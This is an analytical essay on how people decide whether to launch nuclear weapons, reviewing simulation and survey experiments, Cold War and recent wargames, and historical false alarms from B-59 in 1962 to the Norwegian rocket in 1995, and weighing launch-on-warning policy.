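Published accounts differ on how many people launched. The Financial Times reported 90 per cent of 79 participants, which would be about 71 people. Riles gives two-thirds, which would be about 53 if it refers to the same group. Kütt told The Guardian, without giving a percentage, that most people escalated and "only very few decided not to respond" (quoted in Virtual Uncle's *You have full control of the United States' arsenal of nuclear weaponry*). The researchers have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive as *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), but the archive's description includes no launch rate. The two percentages may come from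 different parts of the project or from different definitions of a launch. It is safe to say that most participants launched, but neither percentage is reliable enough to quote as the result.

According to Riles, participants launched even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be a false alarm. Weiner told The Guardian that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. She thinks people in a crisis fall back on learned language and habits, and so try to protect the missiles when they should be thinking about survival.

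Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security summarises the results as a challenge to the idea that any US president would respond rationally to an incoming strike. That is a strong conclusion to draw from students and policy professionals. Nobody died when they chose a strike, and some may have wanted to see what the simulation would do next. But the headset recreates the hurry and confusion that written surveys leave out, and people with relevant experience took it seriously. Richard Burt, who negotiated nuclear arms reductions with the Soviet Union for President George H. W. Bush, said people come out of it changed.

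### An explicit option not to launch

Weiner wondered whether a president looking at a list of nuclear strikes might forget that they can all be refused. She and colleagues including Kütt, Slovic and Post tested this in a survey experiment. Some participants saw three nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others saw the same kind of list with a fourth option, not to launch. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option, the researchers reported in the summary of a talk at Stanford's CISAC, *What Have Survey Experiments Taught Us About Decisions to Use Nuclear Weapons?* (2025).

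Weiner told Scientific American for *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* that the additional people who held back would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. She infers that they had wanted to hold back all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody had offered.

A more mundane explanation is that people expect to pick from the listed answers in a survey, and some may have thought they had to. A president knows, at least when calm, that refusing is allowed, so listing the option to refuse might change fewer minds in the White House than it did in the survey. The size of the effect in the survey is also hard to judge, because neither account gives percentages. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, list the full study as a manuscript.

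Weiner concludes that every nuclear briefing should include "an option presented with equal visual and audio support to not launch", a change that would cost almost nothing. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format, along with non-nuclear responses and ways to signal restraint.

Such a page might push the president towards holding back, but a page that lists only strikes pushes the other way, and no layout is neutral. The change also removes no options and doesn't slow a president who wants to launch. In a false alarm, "pause and verify" would probably be the more useful line, because it gives the president something to order. It would need a note beside it saying that the submarines could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. Otherwise, a president under time pressure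 could read "pause" as giving up the country's weapons.

### Using a nuclear weapon to shorten a war

The best-known experiments on deliberate nuclear use describe an imaginary war with Iran. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first in 2017, with a scenario modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has attacked the United States, which can either win a ground war but lose 20,000 soldiers, or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent of the Americans in the study preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill 2 million, Scientific American reports. In each case, about 59 per cent would have backed a president who ordered the strike.

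Slovic, Post, McDermott and two colleagues expanded on this scenario in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In the autumn of 2024, they surveyed 2,957 American adults online, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Seven of the 14 surveys described a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other seven described one that would kill 2 million. The number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued also varied, from 100 to 40,000. One pair of surveys mentioned no military deaths, only political tension and public opposition to the war.

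The share of participants who preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8 per cent when no American deaths were mentioned to 50 per cent when 40,000 American deaths were expected. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million Iranians rose less, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

The number of Iranian deaths had surprisingly little influence when few American lives were at risk. With 100 American soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike, whether it would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. Those who chose the larger strike were accepting 20,000 Iranian deaths for each American life. Support for the two strikes differed only once expected American losses reached about 8,000. The researchers attribute this to psychic numbing and to the way people compare numbers. A loss of 40,000 looks much larger beside 100,000 than beside 2 million,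 and some participants explained their choice in those terms. One wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok."

These answers may be appalling, but they could still be consistent. Two further surveys give some evidence of inconsistency. In these, the strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. It attracted less support than a strike that would reduce them from 8,000 to none, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. Prospect theory, a leading account of how people judge gains and losses, predicts this because people give each additional death less weight than the one before, so preventing the last remaining deaths matters most to them. But participants may also have thought that a strike that left 12,000 soldiers to die would do little to end the war.

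### Who supported a strike

The researchers asked about eight attitudes that they consider signs of punitiveness, a readiness to see wrongdoers suffer. These included support for the death penalty, belief in Hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. People who endorsed at least five were almost five times as likely to prefer a nuclear strike as those who endorsed one or none.

Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the smaller strike (43.5 per cent against 20.6). Among highly punitive people, support was nearly equal (46.9 per cent of Republicans and 46.7 per cent of Democrats). The researchers conclude that punitiveness explains most of the difference between the parties. However, their punitiveness index also includes questions on gun rights, abortion, the southern border and Confederate monuments. These questions divide Americans by party whatever they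 think about punishment, so the index will account for a lot of partisan disagreement. The index still predicts support for a strike within each party, which is better evidence that personality or moral outlook matters.

Women supported the strikes more often than men whenever the survey gave a number of American deaths, and less often when it didn't. Their written comments suggest they wanted to protect the troops. Women who preferred a strike were also more likely than men who did to prefer it only slightly.

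The finding on punitiveness is the most troublesome for the design of launch procedures, because opinions people held long before the crisis mattered more than a twentyfold change in civilian deaths.

### How the list of strikes changed the answer

Participants in these surveys first chose between the ground war and a single nuclear strike. Later they read that the military had revised its plan and now had two possible targets in the city. A bomb on one would kill 100,000 people, and a bomb on the other would kill 2 million. They then chose again, this time among the ground war and the two strikes.

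| Strike that participants saw first | Support for that strike alone | Later support for killing 100,000 | Later support for killing 2 million | Later support for either strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Among people who had first seen the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent when the smaller strike was added to the options. Of these people, 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one. Another 169 switched to it from the ground war, including one who disliked thinking this way but found the smaller death toll "kind of like a bargain".

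Scientific American, which covered the study before publication, and *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, by three of the study's authors, both called this the decoy effect. The published paper says it isn't. A decoy is an option that is plainly worse than another on the list and makes that other option look good. A strike that kills 2 million people would be a decoy beside one that achieves the same result and kills 100,000. But the option the researchers added here was the better of the two. They did add a decoy for the people who had first seen the smaller strike, and total support rose only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. A few people switched to the smaller strike, as the theory predicts, but more moved away from it, some to the ground war and some to the larger bomb.

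The researchers' explanation is comparative evaluation. People can't feel how bad 100,000 deaths are, but they can see that 100,000 is far fewer than 2 million. The smaller strike therefore becomes the "better bomb", and choosing it can feel virtuous. A related study of how Americans explain such choices, *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025), also connects people's reasoning with this effect.

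Part of the rise needs no such explanation, because a person can consistently oppose killing 2 million people to save 20,000 soldiers but accept killing 100,000. The table helps to separate this part from the rest. The researchers assigned people to the surveys at random, and by the end everyone was choosing from the same three options. If preferences were stable, support for nuclear use should have been about the same in both groups. Instead it was 32.2 per cent in one and 40.0 in the other, and with more than 1,200 people in each, chance is an unlikely reason. This comparison suggests that consistent preferences explain between four and five points of the rise, and that the other eight or so come from having considered the larger strike first.

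An adviser could produce the same effect by describing the largest strike first, even if every fact in the briefing were correct and the adviser did not intend to influence the choice.

This isn't enough reason to remove small options from the list. If each participant who first saw the larger strike had been president once, adding the smaller strike would have cut the average number of Iranians killed per decision from about 550,000 to about 140,000, because so many supporters of the larger strike switched. Nuclear use would have become more common but much less deadly. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether more nuclear strikes follow. In the scenario, the strike ends the war and nobody retaliates. In a real war, the first nuclear attack since 1945 might lead to others, and then the number of presidents willing to launch would matter more than the size of the first bomb.

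### Reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Most participants in the 2026 study didn't want a nuclear strike. About 70 per cent of choices were for the ground war, and many people gave moral reasons or feared that other countries would follow the American example. Seeing both strikes on one list had the opposite of the usual effect on 59 people, who switched from a strike to the ground war. One of them reasoned that soldiers know what they signed up for, while civilians had no such choice.

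Americans are stricter when asked about the principle of using nuclear weapons. Researchers at UMass Amherst surveyed 1,500 of them and found that 83 per cent thought a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. More than half wanted much tighter conditions for any launch than US policy now sets, and people with military training gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. If people applied that rule to the Iran scenario, support for bombing a city could hardly reach 50 per cent. Evidently, many abandon the principle when they have to weigh it against a specific number of American soldiers' lives.

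The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of wargames that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. These were the kind of people who would have advised a president, and they argued with one another for hours or days, whereas a survey participant decides alone in a few minutes. The games therefore resemble a slow crisis more closely than the surveys do, but they offer little guidance on a seven-minute decision.

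A larger and more recent set of games supports the same conclusion. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 115 teams, a total of 580 players, at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

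No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Many wrote that they would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. Even so, the share of teams that increased the readiness of their nuclear forces rose from 33 to 81 per cent, although an adversary could misread the move.

### Players who gave up control of the launch

Schneider and her colleagues studied how the threat of hacking would affect these decisions. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear missiles. Some read an intelligence report that the enemy had such a weapon against them. Other teams received both pieces of information or neither.

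In the games, every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyberweapon. Among the teams that had it, 21 per cent of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, compared with 11 per cent of those that were. Teams that were only vulnerable tended to hold back, partly because they doubted that their own missiles would work. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to fire them early. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. These percentages represent only a handful of teams, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

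Fear of losing the ability to retaliate led many vulnerable teams to give lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, as Eisenhower had done, or to make the launch automatic. One team planned to stress its "dead hand orders", meaning instructions to retaliate even if the leadership could no longer give a command. Another wanted to disconnect its command system and leave it at "an autonomous level". Some teams intended to tell the enemy about these arrangements, hoping to deter a cyberattack.

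In the milder first scenario, a third team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a commander who mistook a computer failure for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war even though no one had fired a missile at the country. The team gave the order because of an intelligence report, and in a real crisis such a report could be wrong.

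The researchers made the cyberweapon far more powerful than they thought likely in reality, to see whether even an extreme threat would matter. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves, so nobody faced the consequences of giving up control. Real leaders would also hear from officers who have spent their careers preventing unauthorised launches. The games are good evidence that intelligent people find delegation and automation attractive when they are afraid of losing command, but not of how often a government would adopt either.

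### From the public to leaders

*The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that these findings apply to presidents and generals because they have the same kind of brain as everyone else. On this view, expertise does not protect people from psychic numbing or misleading comparisons, and a rushed briefing full of technical options may make both worse. The premise is surely right, but people with the same kind of brain can still react differently to the same situation. A surgeon, for example, can stay calm at the sight of blood when a patient would faint. Training, advisers and responsibility might similarly change how a leader decides. To find out, researchers would need to test people with some experience of government.

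Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on the influence of public opinion. Researchers from Prague and elsewhere asked 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 government employees in Britain and the United States to imagine that they were the national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of American or British troops with missiles and nerve agents, and the leader was choosing between nuclear and conventional strikes in return. Some participants read that about four-fifths of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that the same proportion opposed it.

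Public support made a large difference. The share of American employees likely to recommend nuclear use was 34 per cent when the public was opposed and 57 per cent when it was in favour. The share rose from 26 to 42 per cent among British employees and from 19 to 35 per cent among members of parliament, though the parliamentary difference narrowly missed statistical significance because the sample was small.

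In another scenario, North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and the question was whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Public opinion had a smaller effect in this case, and the effect was statistically clear only among the British employees. In a third scenario, Pakistan had attacked Indian troops with nuclear weapons. All three groups thought India was more likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the Indian public wanted it, so public opinion may also affect what leaders expect from other countries.

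These results make surveys of the public more relevant, because leaders may pay attention to what the public wants even if they don't think like it. But the researchers did not test whether officials compare strikes as the public does, or become more willing to use nuclear weapons as expected troop losses rise. Most participants were also far from senior. The researchers recruited the government employees through the same online platform that Slovic and his colleagues used, and nobody had to give advice under time pressure. The results on the Iranian attack do suggest that a professional background doesn't guarantee restraint, since a third of the American employees leaned towards a nuclear strike even when the public opposed it.

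The Korean and Vietnam wars give a reason to doubt that the percentages from the public apply to presidents. About 36,000 Americans died in Korea and about 58,000 in Vietnam. In the Iran scenario, losses on that scale led half of the participants to prefer the smaller nuclear strike, yet no president used nuclear weapons in either war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* attributes this partly to fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union and China, and to memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that have since faded. A president fighting a country without a nuclear-armed protector would have less reason to fear a wider war. Still, these were real decisions with real casualties, so they deserve more weight than any survey in estimating how likely a president is to use nuclear weapons.

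The surveys are more useful for learning what can shift a decision than for their raw percentages, which depend heavily on the story that participants read. Comparing two randomly chosen groups isolates the effect of one change, such as an extra option on the list. A change of that kind shifted the responses of the officials and parliamentarians by 16 to 23 percentage points. Presidents are probably susceptible to some such influences, though advisers with time to object might weaken them.

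That reassurance does not hold during an attack warning, when there is hardly any time to object. The evidence is weakest for this situation, because the Nuclear Biscuit is a single project without a settled launch rate. Its participants also knew they could end the simulation by taking off the headset, unlike people who have received real warnings of a nuclear attack.

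## What happened in real nuclear false alarms

Officers and officials have several times received what looked like news of a nuclear attack, and each time someone recognised the mistake before anyone fired. Declassified documents and memoirs describe five of these episodes. In four, people or machines mistook something harmless for incoming missiles. In the earliest, the captain of a Soviet submarine was under great strain and seems to have misread real explosions and gunfire, without any false alarm from a sensor.

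### The submarine B-59, 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that the American sailors hunting them did not know about these torpedoes. The US Navy dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow on 24 October, but the submarine commanders later told interviewers that they never received the message (National Security Archive, 2012).

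On 27 October, American destroyers surrounded B-59. The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by a signals intelligence officer on board. He describes about four hours of explosions beside the hull. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, the batteries were almost empty, and there was so much carbon dioxide that the duty officers fainted one after another. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. After an especially violent blast, he ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that the war might already have started above them. He decided to surface after consulting Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and the political officer.

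In other accounts, the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in a 2012 interview that American aircraft and ships harassed B-59 so aggressively that Savitsky thought they were attacking (summarised in National Security Archive, 2022). By Ketov's account, Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. According to Peace News's summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, the signal was an apology for an American aircraft's behaviour.

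Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997. In the English text, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he doesn't mention a decision about the nuclear torpedo or his own part in one. He recalls that an aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights a second or more before it opened fire. By the time Savitsky could see again, the aircraft was clearly firing past the submarine. Arkhipov thought that a captain who dived at the first shots would never have wondered where the aircraft was aiming.

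Historians still disagree about whether Savitsky gave the order. In 2002, the other submarine commanders didn't believe he had. Two more officers from B-59 have since supported Orlov's account, but none of the three witnessed the exchange on the tower, and all described it decades later. It is also unclear who could have stopped a launch. Peace News reports that Savitsky needed the consent of Arkhipov and the political officer. On another submarine, B-130, a security officer told the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. But the captains had also received spoken instructions to use the weapon if an American attack holed the hull.

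The explosions and gunfire were real, so a better sensor wouldn't have corrected Savitsky's mistake. He needed to know what the Americans meant by them, and Moscow had received part of that information three days earlier.

### Why a single warning is weak evidence

A warning sensor sensitive enough to catch every missile will also react to other things. In 1979, American duty officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America, or about one every five days, and none was an attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, that warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, but other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar.

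The main protection against such errors is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. Something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, radar echoes from the moon set off a false report of an attack, but the moon has no rocket exhaust for a satellite to detect.

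A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the second sensor adds. Suppose the chance of an attack beginning in any given hour is 1 in 1,000,000, and a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 hour in 10,000. Over a billion hours, 1,000 attacks would begin, and the satellites would detect 990 of them. In the remaining hours, they would give about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that a satellite warning is real is therefore 990 out of 100,990, or about 1 per cent.

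A second warning could come from a radar that also detects 99 per cent of attacks, has a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000 and makes its mistakes independently of the satellites. The radar would also warn of an attack in about 980 of the 990 real attacks but in only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. If both systems warn of an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 out of 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

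| | Hours in which an attack begins | Hours without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Satellites give a warning | 990 | about 100,000 |
| Radar also gives a warning | about 980 | about 100 |

If the radar detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000.

A warning from a satellite system that gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours is weak evidence of an attack, but only because attacks are so rare. An officer could easily treat it as near certain because the system sounds so reliable. In a crisis, the chance of an attack before any warning would be higher. If it were 1 in 1,000 for each hour, the satellite warning alone would raise it to about 91 per cent, a level that takes two sensors to reach in peacetime. An officer who overestimated the danger in a crisis would therefore also put too much trust in the first alarm.

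Even the double warning is false in about one case in eleven, and the 91 per cent figure holds only if the two sensors err independently. A fault in a computer that handles data from both could make them appear to agree. The faults in 1979 and 1980 were in the computer and communications equipment, not in the sensors.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed what looked like a full-scale Soviet attack to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The same data appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

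Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had already recognised the risk and asked for a separate test computer, but was refused the money.

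In 1979, NORAD's display falsely showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brown reported that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something wrong in less than a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers but not the president, and those officers judged the warning false within six minutes of the first alarm.

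NORAD had meanwhile sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that none of them went to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and could ask the commanders, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

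Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the incident and told Carter privately that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, found the reply insulting. He wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

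Seven months later, a different fault caused another false alarm. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

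NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater found that a faulty 46-cent chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of their own outgoing messages. When they ran the equipment in the same configuration on 6 June to find the fault, it set off the alarm again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again in tests.

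Within minutes of the first alarm, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. There was still some confusion, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers busy tracing bad data might overlook a real attack that followed it.

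The most famous story about these alarms probably dates from that night. Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

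Gates links the calls to the 1979 training tape, as did the National Security Archive in 2012. Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m., while the November alarm came during the day. The figure of 2,200 is also what one would expect from a chip that turned zeros into twos. If the June date and Gates's account are both right, the officers with access to the sensor data doubted the alarm almost at once, but the man about to call the president, who had only the phone calls to go on, believed it.

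### Petrov's satellite warning, 1983

Relations between the superpowers were very bad in 1983. A secret American review later concluded that Washington might have "placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). On 1 September that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

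Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new system of early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and the screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Soviet leaders would have needed much of a missile's half-hour flight to decide and respond, so Petrov had only a few minutes to assess the warning. He reported a false alarm. A satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

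Petrov told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut. He also had reasons: he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellites, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. However, the radars could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of confirmation in the first few minutes meant little. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty.

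Petrov made a good decision that may have prevented a disaster, but nobody can know whether the next person in the chain of command would have made it too. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to convince the political leaders, and they could have waited for the radars or noticed for themselves that five missiles were very few. But those leaders feared a surprise attack, and a confident report from the duty officer would have left them less time to decide.

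Petrov's best argument would have failed at NORAD in 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile might have been meant to explode high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. The radar had correctly detected a real rocket. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, so the failure was in communication, as it had been with B-59.

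The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He conferred with his military leaders while the radars followed the rocket. A submarine missile fired from those waters could have reached Russia in little more than ten minutes, so he had less time than an American president would have in an attack from Russian soil. Within minutes, the trackers could tell that the rocket wouldn't land in Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

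The claim by Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, that this was the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age is hard to believe. There was no crisis at the time, the radars had detected only one rocket, and Russia's satellites were watching for launches from American missile fields. Yeltsin also had a reason to dramatise the event, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and he wanted to look in command. No public record establishes what he and his generals said to each other. The episode is better evidence that an ordinary clerical failure can activate a president's nuclear briefcase than that Yeltsin was close to launching.

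### Whether the safeguards worked

After the American false alarm in 1979, Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed" because people had been able to override a computer's mistake. After the alarms of June 1980, he warned that more would follow but promised that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the system as a whole had worked properly and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

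Officers caught the errors well below the level of the president. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats. Only four alarms in that time led to a threat assessment conference, and one of those was a response to real missiles that the Soviet Union had fired in a training exercise. By October 1980, nobody had ever convened the third and highest kind of conference, which includes the president.

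The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the same events in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and was much less reassured. He called them "normal accidents", meaning failures that are bound to happen in a complex system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought that the alarms were symptoms of bad design, but that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. He also thought that officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if the two countries had been in a serious crisis.

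Events between the two alarms support Sagan. Brown assured Carter in November 1979 that the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. In March 1980, NORAD's commander wrote of "stringent safeguards" against a repetition. Three more false alerts followed in May and June, because the new rules dealt with test data and the fault was now in the communications equipment. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports that NORAD then made further changes, including a display of its outgoing messages and a separate test centre that cost $16 million. GAO was harsher than the senators, concluding that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

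Brown and Sagan largely agreed on what had happened, but Brown judged the system by how people handled the errors, while Sagan looked at how many errors there were and how little the organisation learned from them. Brown's view is convincing for the alarms he described, but Sagan's is the better guide to the future because the next fault is unlikely to resemble earlier ones.

### What a record of survival can prove

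Concluding that human judgment is reliable because it has always worked ignores survivorship bias. If someone had launched on a false alarm, a nuclear war might have killed the historians and destroyed the archives. So anyone alive to study these alarms will find that they ended well, whether the system was very safe or merely lucky.

Five cases are also too few to show whether the risk was low or the world was lucky. Suppose that each episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear launch. The chance that all five would end without one would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Even if the risk had been 45 per cent each time, all five would have ended without a launch about once in twenty tries. These percentages illustrate the limits of a small sample and do not estimate the true risk, because the episodes were not equally dangerous.

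Survivorship bias would not hide a launch that a president ordered and then cancelled, or many smaller failures, because these would have left witnesses. If American false alarms had often come close to causing a war, some would probably have reached the president, but up to 1980 none had led to the conference in which a president would take part. However, secrecy hides some near misses. The B-59 incident did not become public for more than thirty years, and outsiders learned of the false alert of 28 May 1980 only in 2012.

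Luck mattered more in some episodes than in others. An essay published by George Mason University calls luck the "indispensable ingredient" in the B-59 affair, and if Ketov's account is right, part of that luck was an officer getting stuck on a stairway. Petrov was lucky that the clouds made the system report five missiles instead of five hundred. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon needed less luck because they received satellite and radar data on submarine missiles directly as well as through NORAD, an arrangement designed for such situations.

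In all five cases, the people who prevented escalation had some evidence against the alarm. Arkhipov could see the American signals, the officers at SAC and the Pentagon had screens that showed no missiles, Petrov's warning was of an implausibly small attack, and the Russian trackers could see that the rocket was going the wrong way. These episodes are good evidence that people can reject a false warning when they have such information and a few minutes to consider it, but they provide very little evidence about what people would do if every source indicated an attack.

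Time can also run out before any such evidence arrives. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. It was a false alarm, caused by an old rocket body falling from orbit, but Odom found the call "chilling" and told Brzezinski it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

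### Ending launch on warning

A country could gain time by no longer planning to launch on warning. If a president waited for the first nuclear explosion before launching, a false alarm would become clear when no warhead arrived. The alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 would all have been over in about half an hour, even if every officer had believed them. This would not have helped on B-59, where the captain thought the attack had already begun.

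The idea of launching on warning dates back to the first warning systems. In 1959, Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the White House, pointed out that early detection would give the United States time to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed", according to the National Security Archive. Bruce Blair argued that planners weakened an older safeguard when they made launch under attack part of the war plans in the late 1970s, because there was then less insistence on confirming that a nuclear attack was really under way.

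The main objection is still Wiesner's, that the United States could lose its land-based missiles. In 2025, it had about 400 in silos, each with one warhead, and more than twice as many warheads on submarines. The submarines could still retaliate, but the president would have fewer options, and little in reserve if an enemy ever learned to find submarines or cut their communications. An enemy sure that the United States would wait might also be more tempted to attack the silos, although it would still have to expect retaliation from the submarines.

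With these invented numbers, a president who launched after both sensors had given a warning would save the land-based missiles in about ten cases out of eleven and start a nuclear war by mistake in the other. With the submarines safe and able to retaliate, launching looks like a bad choice. It would be less clearly bad if waiting could leave the country unable to retaliate at all, for instance because the first explosions killed the president and cut communications. A policy of waiting would therefore need a command system that could survive those explosions and successors who could give the order to retaliate.

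The Soviet Union built an extreme version of such a system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. If Perimeter lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, it would allow a few officers in a deep bunker to launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. In principle, this could make leaders more patient, since they would not have to fire on a doubtful warning to be sure of retaliation. Blair was uneasy that it left the launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

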